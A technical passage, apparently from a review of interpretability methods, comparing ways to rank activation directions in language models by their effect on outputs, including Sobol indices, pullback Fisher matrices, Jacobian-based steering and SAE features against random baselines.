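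Random rotations give a baseline for any of these choices. If the output were linear in uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream would explain on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of the output variance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline of ten covariance-matched random controls. But the paper tests a gradient-based subspace as a whole and doesn't rank the directions inside it.

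### Coordinates that depend on one another

Suppose the output is simply $Y = a$, and a second coordinate $b$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $a$ on ordinary text. Pushing the activation along $b$ does nothing. If both are standard normal, four ways of scoring them give four different answers:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index, redrawing each coordinate given the other | 0.19 | 0 |
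| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Total index, redrawing each coordinate independently | 1 | 0 |

The first-order index of $b$ is high because $b$ predicts $a$ well. This makes the index useful for monitoring a model but misleading for steering it.

*Conditional resampling*, in the second row, redraws one coordinate from its distribution given the current values of the others. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it makes $a$ look weak, because $a$ hardly varies once we know $b$. So two SAE features that nearly always appear together could both score close to zero, even if pushing either one would change the answer. The distribution of one coordinate given hundreds of others is also hard to learn.

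*Shapley effects* use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. We learn the inputs one at a time in a random order, credit each with the extra share of variance it explains, and average over all orders. If we learn $b$ first, it gets 0.81 and $a$ gets the remaining 0.19. If we learn $a$ first, it gets all the credit. On average, $b$ gets 0.405 and $a$ gets 0.595. Unlike Sobol indices, these shares sum to 1 even when the inputs are correlated, but $b$ gets about 40% of the credit despite having no effect. The exact calculation also needs a value for every subset of inputs, and 20 directions have more than a million subsets.

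Only the last row matches influence in the sense of how the output changes when we push activations along a direction. Redrawing independently separates $a$ from $b$, but only by creating combinations that text would rarely or never produce.

Making no interventions avoids such combinations. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, developed a method for analog neural networks, whose inputs they could observe but not set. To estimate a first-order index, they sort existing samples into bins by the value of one input. They compute the output's variance within each bin, average it over the bins, divide by the total variance and subtract the result from 1. They reuse the same samples for every input, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The method can handle more than 10,000 inputs, and a streaming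 version processes samples in batches instead of holding them all in memory.

For a language model, this would mean recording activations and outputs on ordinary text. The usual bins hold equal numbers of samples, but SAE features are zero on most tokens, so two bin edges can land on the same value and break the calculation. Portone and colleagues use bins of equal width instead. This also reduced a bias in their test function, where equal-count bins underestimated the index of a squared, normally distributed input even with 100,000 samples, because the outermost bins were so wide that the output's average changed a lot within them.

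The estimates are also noisy. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, small errors on the many unimportant inputs pushed the sum of the estimated indices far above its limit of 1. A true index can't be negative, so Portone and colleagues use the spread of the negative estimates to gauge the noise, and treat any index below four times that spread as indistinguishable from zero. Even a perfect estimate would give $b$ a score of 0.81, so the method could shortlist directions for a pushing experiment but couldn't replace the experiment. The method also relies on first-order indices, which miss interactions, because total indices need far more samples. In one of Portone and colleagues' test functions, first-order indices account for only 35% of the variance.

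### Activations that no text would produce

Redrawing coordinates independently can produce unrealistic activations even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose that, in a certain plane, real activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 10 centered at the origin. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so PCA would leave them alone. But redrawing them independently can give (10, 10), which lies outside the circle, or (0, 0), which is 10 away from every real activation. ICA can't fix this either, because no linear change of coordinates makes the two independent.

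The model still returns probabilities for such an *off-manifold activation*, but they may be poor evidence of how it processes text. In a small synthetic network, Guo and colleagues replaced one component's output with its output on another input. The component's index was about 0.01 when the two inputs were closely matched, but with randomly chosen inputs it rose above 1, which is impossible for a real Sobol index. This happened because the random swaps broke a relationship between the component and the rest of the activation that the later part of the network relied on.

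The standard Sobol design is especially prone to this problem because it draws every coordinate of its starting points independently. A safer design starts from a real activation and changes one coordinate to its value in another real activation, preferably one from a similar prompt. Morris trajectories could also start from real activations, but the changes accumulate, so the last points on a long trajectory would have few original coordinates left. A radial design avoids this by returning to the starting activation after every step. However, the results no longer estimate the Sobol index exactly, because that index averages over all combinations of the coordinates.

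### Turning a distribution into a score

The usual way to get a single number from a next-token distribution is to pick a logit margin. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) instead analyzes two outputs separately, to remove information about gender from a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. For each of 20 directions in the model's final embedding, it computes one total index for predicting gender and another for predicting occupation, because a single ranking would hide the difference between them. It then removes the directions with the highest ratio of the gender index to the occupation index.

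Another approach is to combine the outputs. *MS-BACO* calculates a neuron's total effect on each output and adds them up, which gives every output equal weight, however little it varies. Suppose one output has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. Neuron A explains 10% of the first and nothing of the second, while neuron B explains half of the second and nothing of the first. Adding the shares puts B ahead, 0.5 to 0.1. If we add the variances before dividing,

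$$T_i = \frac{\sum_v \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y_v \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\sum_v \text{Var}(Y_v)},$$

then A leads by 10/101 to 0.5/101. With a language model, we would also have to decide whether $Y_v$ is a token's probability or its logit. Probabilities give the most weight to tokens that are sometimes likely. Logits give as much weight to thousands of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

KL divergence has its own version of the total index. Let $\bar p$ be the average output distribution over all inputs, and $\bar p_{\sim i}$ the average over input $i$ alone, with the others fixed. Then

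$$T_i^{\text{KL}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \bar p_{\sim i})]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \bar p)]}$$

always lies between 0 and 1, for the same reason that the ordinary total index does: the denominator equals the numerator plus a term that can't be negative. It covers the whole distribution without a choice between logits and probabilities. But estimating $\bar p_{\sim i}$ well takes several redraws of input $i$ for each setting of the others, where the Jansen estimator needs only one.

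### Sobol indices on concept directions

In *CRAFT*, the first of the closely related studies, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) factored an image classifier's activations into two matrices with no negative entries, $A \approx UW^\top$. The columns of $W$ are directions, which they call concepts, and $U$ records how much of each concept an image contains. They then multiplied each concept's coefficient by a random *mask* between 0 and 1 and computed total Sobol indices for the masks.

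This avoids the problem of dependent inputs, because the masks are independent even though the coefficients aren't. It also changes what the index measures. If the output is linear, with weight $w_i$ on concept $i$, the mask contributes a variance of $(u_i w_i)^2/12$, so a concept that is absent from an image has an index of zero for that image. The sampled activations are also unusual, because on average every concept has half its normal strength and the original activation sits at the corner of the range, where every mask equals 1.

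Fel and colleagues tested the ranking by removing concepts from the most to the least important and measuring how fast the score of the predicted class fell. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts back. In both tests, the Sobol order changed the score faster than an order based on TCAV, an earlier method that uses the output's gradient along each concept. The result held over five runs of 100,000 images each, and when they found the directions with PCA or ICA. The comparison somewhat favours Sobol, because the test sets the concepts' coefficients to zero and the Sobol masks scale the same coefficients towards zero.

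*COCKATIEL* applies the method to text. Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews, and extracted concepts from the small classification network at the end of the model. Removing concepts in Sobol order lowered the classifier's score faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. The researchers repeated the test on ten sets of 10,000 reviews.

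This is direct evidence that a Sobol ranking of activation directions can beat a random ranking, but the test is fairly easy. The random baseline shuffles directions that the factorization had already selected, rather than drawing random directions from the activation space. The concepts also sit just before the end of the network. If only a linear layer follows and the score is a logit, the concepts can't interact, and sorting them by the size of $u_i w_i$ would give the same order for each review without any sampling. In the middle of a language model, many nonlinear layers would follow, so the extra computation in a Sobol analysis could be more useful.

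### Swapping layers in GPT-2 and Qwen

Guo and colleagues did work inside generative models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, treats the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as one unit, which gives 24 units in GPT-2 small. For each factual prompt, they find a donor among the ten prompts most similar in their logit margin and in how strongly each layer contributes to the output. They overwrite one unit's output at the final token with the donor's and measure the new margin $Y'$ between the correct answer and a wrong one. A second intervention sets the unit's output to zero. Both get the same score, averaged over 500 matched pairs:

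$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y')^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

With swaps, the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ranked 1st of 24, with an index of 0.181. It ranked lower on three standard scores: 9th by zeroing its output, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits, and 13th by a gradient-based estimate. In one example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but "Yahoo" fell from 1st to 95th place after a swap from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. The layer seems to carry information about the kind of question, since the index was 0.081 when the donor prompt was about the same relation, such as citizenship, and 0.214 when both the relation and the subject differed.

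The ranking was also somewhat useful for choosing which units to keep. Keeping only its top two units and zeroing the other 22 left the correct answer in first place for 70.0% of prompts, compared with 57.4% for the top two units by the zeroing score.

Besides swapping, the way the changes are summarized probably contributes to the jump from 9th to 1st. In an appendix, the first feed-forward layer also ranks 1st when the squared formula above is applied to the zeroing results. Squaring favours units with rare, large effects, and this layer's index varied widely between relations, from 0.93 for one to below 0.10 for about half of them.

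Guo and colleagues interpret a swap index above the zeroing index as a sign that a unit carries content specific to the prompt, but part of that gap follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a unit adds an amount to the margin that varies between prompts with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Swapping in an independent donor changes the margin by the difference of two draws, which has an expected square of $2s^2$. Zeroing changes it by a single draw, which has an expected square of $s^2 + m^2$. When $m = 0$, the swap index is therefore twice the zeroing index, and this is the highest ratio the linear model allows. The measured ratio was 2.31 in GPT-2 small, not far above that limit, while the first feed-forward layer of Qwen reached 5.37, which the linear model can't explain. They also compared swaps with replacing the output by its average, but the positive result adds little because the linear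 model predicts one for every unit that varies.

Is the swap index a true Sobol index? It uses the Jansen formula, but the formula measures a share of variance only if the swap is an exact redraw and the units are independent. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between their index and an ideal one:

$$|ST - ST^\star| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

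Here $B$ is a limit on the size of the output, and $v_0$ is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal case. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far a swap is from an exact redraw, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures how far the units are from independence. Better-matched donors reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$. The bound held in a synthetic network where both errors were controlled, but controlling them is much harder in a language model.

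They flag any index above 1. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, they flagged 3 of 72 results, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. One came from a task in which the model continues a repeated pattern, where swapping the first feed-forward layer moved the correct word, "refining", from 1st to 3,408th place. An index of 0.2 could be just as distorted but would not be flagged, so the check catches only large failures. More reassuringly, the index of the first feed-forward layer in factual recall stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether the donor was the closest match or a random prompt. But replacing the layer's output with random noise still gave 0.101, more than half the original score, so a large part of the index may reflect disruption of any kind.

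The units also aren't inputs in the usual sense, because each layer feeds the next. A Sobol index would hold the other 23 units fixed while one changes, but here the later layers recompute their outputs after each swap. When Guo and colleagues froze the late layers at their original outputs, the mean squared change in the margin fell by 82%, so those layers account for most of the effect. Directions at a single layer wouldn't have this problem, because all their coordinates enter the rest of the network at the same point. One coordinate can be swapped while the others stay fixed, and the later layers are part of the function being analysed.

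## Can gradients find the most influential directions without sampling?

For small pushes, gradients can find the most influential direction without a list of candidates, which Morris screening and Sobol indices require. The model's derivatives at one activation form a matrix that gives the effect of a small push along any direction, and linear algebra finds the direction with the largest effect.

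### From a push to a KL divergence

Suppose we push an activation a small distance $\alpha$ along a unit vector $d$. The remaining layers turn this push into a change in the final normalised vector $\lambda$, which in turn changes the output probabilities.

The first step depends on the *Jacobian* $J$ of the remaining layers. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of $\lambda$ changes as coordinate $j$ of the activation increases. A small push $\alpha d$ to the activation therefore moves $\lambda$ by about $u = \alpha Jd$.

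For the second step, recall that each token $v$ has its own row $w_v$ in the unembedding matrix, and that its logit is $w_v \cdot \lambda$. If $u$ raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally, the probabilities stay the same. They change only if some likely tokens gain on others. The *softmax Fisher matrix* $H$ measures this. It is the covariance of the rows $w_v$ when we draw tokens with the model's own probabilities:

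$$H = \sum_v p_v\,(w_v - \bar w)(w_v - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_v w_v.$$

The quantity $u^\top H u$ is then the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by probability.

To get from there to KL divergence, write each token's log-probability as its logit minus $A(\lambda)$, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

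$$\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = A(\lambda + u) - A(\lambda) - \bar w \cdot u.$$

The slope of $A$ is $\bar w$, so the right-hand side is the height of $A$ above its tangent. For a small $u$, that height is half the curvature, and the curvature of $A$ is $H$. Replacing $u$ with $\alpha Jd$ gives the formula for a push at the earlier layer:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

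$G$ is the *pullback Fisher matrix*. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula and shows that the error shrinks with the cube of the push's size.

The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when there is no push, so its slope there is zero. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples the effect. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also has no term for the network's curvature, because that term is multiplied by the same zero slope. The network's first derivatives are therefore enough to compute the second-order effect exactly.

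For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and moving a distance $\alpha$ along $d$ changes the gap between their logits by $2\alpha$. The variance of the logit changes is $4p(1-p)\alpha^2$, so the KL divergence is about $2p(1-p)\alpha^2$. This is $0.18\alpha^2$ nats at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $0.5\alpha^2$ at 0.5 and 0.5, and $0.02\alpha^2$ at 0.99 and 0.01. The same direction can therefore be 25 times as influential on one prompt as on another, even though it changes the logits by the same amount, because the token probabilities are more even.

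### The top eigenvector and active subspaces

At a single activation, the unit vector with the largest $d^\top G d$ is the top *eigenvector* of $G$. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Each later eigenvector is the most influential direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For a uniformly random direction, the expected value of $d^\top G d$ is the average eigenvalue. So unless all the eigenvalues are equal, a small enough push along the top eigenvector changes the output distribution more than a push of the same size in a random direction does on average.

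We can average $G$ over many prompts to find directions that are influential in general. The top eigenvector of the average, $\bar G$, is the unit direction in which a small push causes the largest mean KL divergence.

Engineers use a similar construction called *active subspaces*, which Constantine, Dow and Wang set out in 2014. For a single output $f$, it averages the product of the gradient with itself:

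$$C = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top].$$

The value of $d^\top C d$ is the mean squared gradient of $f$ along $d$. In the four-input model $Y = 2a + b + 3cd$, the gradient is $(2, 1, 3d, 3c)$, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 9 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal holds the mean squared gradients of the four inputs, and the eigenvalues are 9, 9, 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 5 is $s = (2a+b)/\sqrt5$, so gradients alone can find this rotated direction. However, ranking directions by eigenvalue gives a different order from ranking them by variance. Every direction in the plane of $c$ and $d$ scores 9, including the rotated directions $u$ and $v$, while $s$ scores 5 despite having a larger total index than either $u$ or $v$. The rankings can differ because the mean squared gradient is only an upper bound on the variance.

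$G$ has the same form as $C$. It is the average of $\nabla \log p_v\,\nabla \log p_v^\top$ over tokens $v$ drawn from the model's output distribution, so $\bar G$ extends active subspaces from a single output to the whole distribution.

Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, tried the original method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added random noise to the 784 pixels of an image and computed 667 gradients of the score for the predicted digit. One direction captured most of the changes in the score under moderate noise, but stronger noise required two. On 1,000 test images, a quadratic curve along one direction gave nearly the same mean and spread of the score as 50,000 random samples per image. These directions are in pixel space and specific to each image, so the result doesn't show that one set of directions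 would work across many prompts.

The top eigenvector also depends on how we measure length. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) stresses that we could stretch the activation coordinates, and adjust the later weights to match, without changing any output. A given push would still cause the same KL divergence, but its length would change, so another direction could rank first. To rank directions by their effect per standard deviation, we can replace $\bar G$ with $\Sigma^{1/2}\bar G\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of real activations.

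### A few directions cause most of the change

The benefit of finding the top eigenvectors depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 small at 100 contexts per layer. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. To summarise this, they report an *effective rank*, which would be 768 if all directions were equally influential and 1 if only a single direction mattered. They also measure how far $G$ is from a matrix that treats all directions alike, which implies a lower bound on the advantage of the top direction:

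| Layer of GPT-2 small | Median effective rank (out of 768) | KL for the top direction, relative to the average random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | at least about 125 times |
| 6 | 29 | at least about 84 times |
| 9 | 117 | at least about 23 times |
| 11 | 131 | at least about 25 times |

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was only about 3 to 6 out of 4,096. However, Wang and colleagues calculated it from an approximation that keeps 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded 50. They also chose contexts in which the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the verbs they were testing and together had at least 70% of the probability. When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, $H$ can have only a few large eigenvalues, and with two tokens it has exactly one. The effective rank may therefore be higher on more open-ended text.

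Picozzi finds that the eigenvalues decline more gently at the output, after rescaling the unembedding rows. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between the 2nd and the 80th, so the 40th is about a tenth of the 4th. Multiplying each output token's probability by the squared distance of its rescaled row from the average row, then sorting the results, predicts much of this pattern. For the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues, these predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. So part of the unevenness exists before the push reaches any earlier layer, because a few tokens have most of the probability.

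*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports how pushes in different directions change the loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. The length of a push was only weakly correlated with the change in loss, while the gradient's prediction was generally more strongly correlated, especially in later layers and for smaller pushes. This comparison is more informative than the paper's finding that the effect of a push can vary by as much as three orders of magnitude with its direction, because random pushes would produce a similar range even if the loss were exactly linear. In a high-dimensional space, the effects of random pushes of equal length would then follow a normal distribution. Among 1,000 such pushes, the largest effect would typically be more than 1,000 times the smallest, because some pushes would happen to be almost perpendicular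 to the gradient.

### Predicting the effects of real interventions

The formula is for infinitely small pushes, so Picozzi tested it on pushes large enough to measure. Across 99 cases, covering 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters and three depths in each, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

In a test closer to the ranking problem, Picozzi set SAE features to zero, one at a time, in Pythia-410M. Across 303 removals, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation alone. This is strong evidence that gradients can rank a given list of interventions, though it comes from only 57 features at one layer. The high correlation for activation also shows that much of the order depended on how far each removal moved the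 activation vector.

FishBack, the steering method that Wang and colleagues built on $G$, uses the matrix to avoid influential directions. The goal is to change a verb's form, for example from "run" to "runs", while disturbing the other tokens as little as possible. Let $q$ be the gradient of a score for the desired verb form. Among all pushes $\delta$ that raise the score by the same small amount, the one with the smallest total KL divergence is proportional to $G^{-1}q$, with a small adjustment when $G$ has no inverse.

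A two-dimensional example shows how much this can help. Suppose $q = (1, 1)$, and $G$ has eigenvalues of 100 and 1 along the two axes. Raising the score by 1 with a push along $q$ means moving 0.5 along each axis, for a penalty of $\tfrac12(100 \times 0.25 + 0.25) \approx 12.6$. The best push is about $(0.01, 0.99)$, which raises the score by the same amount with a penalty of only about 0.5, because it moves almost entirely along the second, less sensitive axis.

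Wang and colleagues then compared methods after adjusting each push so that the new verb form had the same probability. The figures below are each method's KL divergence on the other tokens divided by FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack changed the distribution over those tokens less. CAA pushes along the difference between two groups' average activations, and ActAdd is the method that produced the wedding vector.

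| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| The best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack without $G$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

These are medians, and those for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. The last row is the most relevant because it isolates the effect of $G$. About three quarters of the way through the larger models, where $G$ was less uneven, the advantage mostly disappeared, with only 1 of 18 comparisons significant in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen. The test covers just three verb endings, and each comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen, the version without $G$ reached only 23–36% of targets, so its figure describes an unusual subset.

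For general use, $G$ would have to work across prompts. In four models, Picozzi learned a push from four prompts and limited its side effects using $G$ averaged over four other prompts, called the reference prompts. When applied to eight new prompts, the push moved the output in the intended direction on average. It disturbed the reference prompts 3 to 6 times less than a push that ignored $G$. It also disturbed them at least 2 times less than a push that used $G$ from the first four prompts, which suggests that an average over one set of prompts predicts the effects on another imperfectly.

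The formula becomes less accurate as pushes grow. In the two-token example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.18 nats for a push of length 1 in either direction. The true change is 0.11 nats if the push favours the likelier token and 0.29 if it favours the other. Recomputing the matrix at points along the push can help. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to input embeddings in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and 50 one-word changes to each. They added up the predicted change at several points between the original and edited prompts. The total had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured change in the output, compared with 0.21 for the plain distance between the embeddings.

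### Gradient-aware dictionaries and the Jacobian lens

Gradients can also help select the directions in an SAE. Olmo and colleagues' *gradient SAE* keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, favouring those that are strongly active and whose removal would change the loss most, as estimated from the gradient. In GPT-2 small, the researchers pushed activations along each feature's decoder direction and measured how much probability this added to the tokens the direction points towards. The average increase was more than five times as large as for an SAE that selected features by activation alone, mostly because the gradient SAE had fewer features with almost no effect. The strongest features in the two SAEs had about equally strong effects.

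*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which produces a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The lens averages the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later token positions, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. Each row of the product is the direction that most raises one token's logit on average. Unlike $\bar G$, this average keeps the sign of the effect, so opposite effects on different prompts cancel, as they do in Morris's $\mu$. The purpose of averaging is to remove effects specific to one context and leave the words that the model is generally disposed to produce.

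In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's vector into a part made from 16 lens directions, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one part or the other between two concepts, scaling all changes to the same size. Swapping the lens parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. The test somewhat favours the lens, which selects directions by their effect on output tokens. Even so, the result shows that most of a concept's vector can have little influence on the answer.

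The lens directions can also matter much more for some tasks than for ordinary text. Removing the ten strongest at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary documents, the same kind of removal changed the next-token prediction much less. A ranking by mean KL divergence on ordinary text could therefore place these directions too low.

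The lens may not work equally well in every model. *J-Lens*, a replication attempt, compared it with the *logit lens*, which skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The comparison tested how well each lens reads activations, so it didn't measure which directions would have more effect when pushed.

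### Directions optimised for a large downstream change

Another way to find influential directions is to search with pushes of a realistic size. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that starts with a random vector of fixed length at an early layer, then uses gradient ascent to adjust the vector to maximise the change in activations at a later layer. Different starting vectors can lead to different results, and the experimenter can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the previous ones.

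The post reports, from informal observation rather than a measured comparison, that random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the answer, while some optimised vectors produced fluent answers of a different kind. On one prompt to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the 32 optimised vectors also produced only rephrasings, so a large change in later activations doesn't guarantee a meaningful change in the answer.

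For small pushes, we can compute the best vectors directly. *Power Steering* explains that they are the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian $J$ between the two layers, which are the top eigenvectors of $J^\top J$. To find the first one without writing out the whole matrix, we can multiply a random vector by $J^\top J$ repeatedly until the most amplified direction dominates. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use a version that finds several at once. These vectors can differ from the eigenvectors of $G$, because $J^\top J$ leaves out $H$ and so gives full weight to changes that raise every likely token's logit equally, which have no effect on the output distribution.

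*Deep Causal Transcoding* goes beyond this linear approximation by training a shallow network to imitate the effects of pushes across ten or more layers. The network's input directions serve as steering vectors.

### Interpreting the top directions

An influential direction may not correspond to a single concept, partly because the eigenvectors of $G$ have to be perpendicular. Suppose the output depends equally on two meaningful directions that are 60 degrees apart, so that $G$ is the sum of $d_1d_1^\top$ and $d_2d_2^\top$. The top eigenvector lies halfway between them, with an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the second is perpendicular to it, with an eigenvalue of 0.5, so neither is one of the meaningful directions. When two eigenvalues are equal, as for $c$ and $d$ in the four-input model, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid eigenvectors.

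Optimised directions aren't unique either. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes perpendicular vectors that produce very similar behaviour. If a small push affected the logits only through its component along one sensitive direction, 800 perpendicular vectors with equal components would each have only about 3.5% of the best direction's effect, so they couldn't all be strong. The vectors may therefore depend on larger, nonlinear effects or act through several sensitive directions. Counting them as 800 separate influences would be misleading in both cases.

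Some gradient-based directions are partly interpretable. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) translates the singular vectors of a model's Jacobian into output tokens, in models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. As with SAE features, these tokens may not match the texts that activate the direction.

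## Do SAE directions change the output more than random directions?

SAE directions usually change the output more than uniformly random directions do. Their advantage shrinks, and in some experiments disappears, when the random directions resemble the differences between real activations. The uneven eigenvalues of the pullback Fisher matrix help explain why the choice of baseline matters so much. If a few directions cause most of the change, any method that favors those directions will change the output more than uniformly random directions do, even if it hasn't found the variables that the model computes with.

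### Types of random direction

An *isotropic* random direction is drawn uniformly from all unit vectors in the space, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream hold 90% of the variance, and that the output responds equally to those 10 and not at all to the rest. On average, an isotropic direction has only 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. A direction that follows the spread of real activations has about 90%, so a small push along it causes nearly 70 times the KL divergence of an equal push along an isotropic direction. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its decoder directions also tend to lie where activations vary, and that alone could make them change the output more than isotropic directions do.

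A *covariance-matched* direction removes this advantage. The experimenter fits a normal distribution to real activations, draws two artificial activations from it, and takes the direction from one to the other. Another option is to use two real activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from unrelated texts. This also preserves any clusters that a normal distribution would miss. If activations are sums of features, as SAEs assume, then the difference is

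$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i,$$

which is a mixture of many feature directions, some with a negative sign. Comparing an SAE direction with this baseline therefore tests whether a push has more effect when it is concentrated on one feature than when it is spread over many.

Researchers can also sample random directions from a smaller subspace. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) draws some of its random directions from the top principal components of the activations, to test whether any change within this high-variance subspace would have a similar effect. A stricter baseline for a chosen SAE feature is a random feature from the same dictionary.

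### The problem with subtracting the original activation

Some early experiments instead pushed the original activation $x$ straight towards another activation $x'$. A push that covers a fraction $t$ of the distance gives

$$x + t(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'.$$

Moving an activation $x$ toward another activation $x'$ adds something new, but it also erases part of what the model had already computed about the text. Halfway to $x'$, every feature of $x$ is at half strength. If the two activations deviate from the average by equal amounts in orthogonal directions, removing what was specific to $x$ accounts for half of the squared length of $x' - x$. A push along an SAE direction only adds, so comparing the two pushes is biased against the SAE direction.

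At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than differences between two unrelated activations, whether the activations were real or artificial. This also changed the interpretation of an earlier result by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, who had found that pushes towards real activations have more effect than pushes towards covariance-matched ones. Their result suggested that the model responds specially to real combinations of features, but the gap almost vanished when Lee and Heimersheim used directions that didn't subtract the original activation. It isn't clear why, since both kinds of direction in the earlier comparison subtracted the same activation.

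### Early results in small models

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, Lindsey took texts on which it was active, set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. These changes affected the loss more than random changes of similar size did. Lindsey calls the results preliminary and notes that isotropic directions are arguably a weak baseline, so Lindsey also tried a stronger one.

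Removing a feature had a much greater effect than doubling it, even though the two changes have the same length and point in opposite directions. For small pushes, the gradient formula would give them equal KL divergence, so the gap suggests that these changes were too large for the formula. It is also another reason not to compare pushes that remove something with pushes that only add.

Wes Gurnee reported a more worrying result the same year. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random isotropic direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to fall in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive.

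Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result, then replaced the isotropic baseline with covariance-matched directions and differences of real activations. These caused about as much KL divergence as the reconstruction errors, although the errors caused more at some layers and less at others. Much of the apparent pathology therefore came from comparing the errors with isotropic directions, which change the output unusually little.

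However, the new baselines may not match the errors perfectly. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. A reconstruction error therefore depends on the activation being reconstructed, unlike a difference between two unrelated activations.

Lee and Heimersheim compared the features of three kinds of SAE. A standard SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. An *end-to-end* SAE learns to preserve the model's output distribution, and a variant also learns to preserve later layers' activations. Every SAE they tested had features that changed the output more than isotropic directions. The comparison with covariance-matched directions depended on the kind of SAE and on its *L0*, the average number of features active at once. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 changed the output more.

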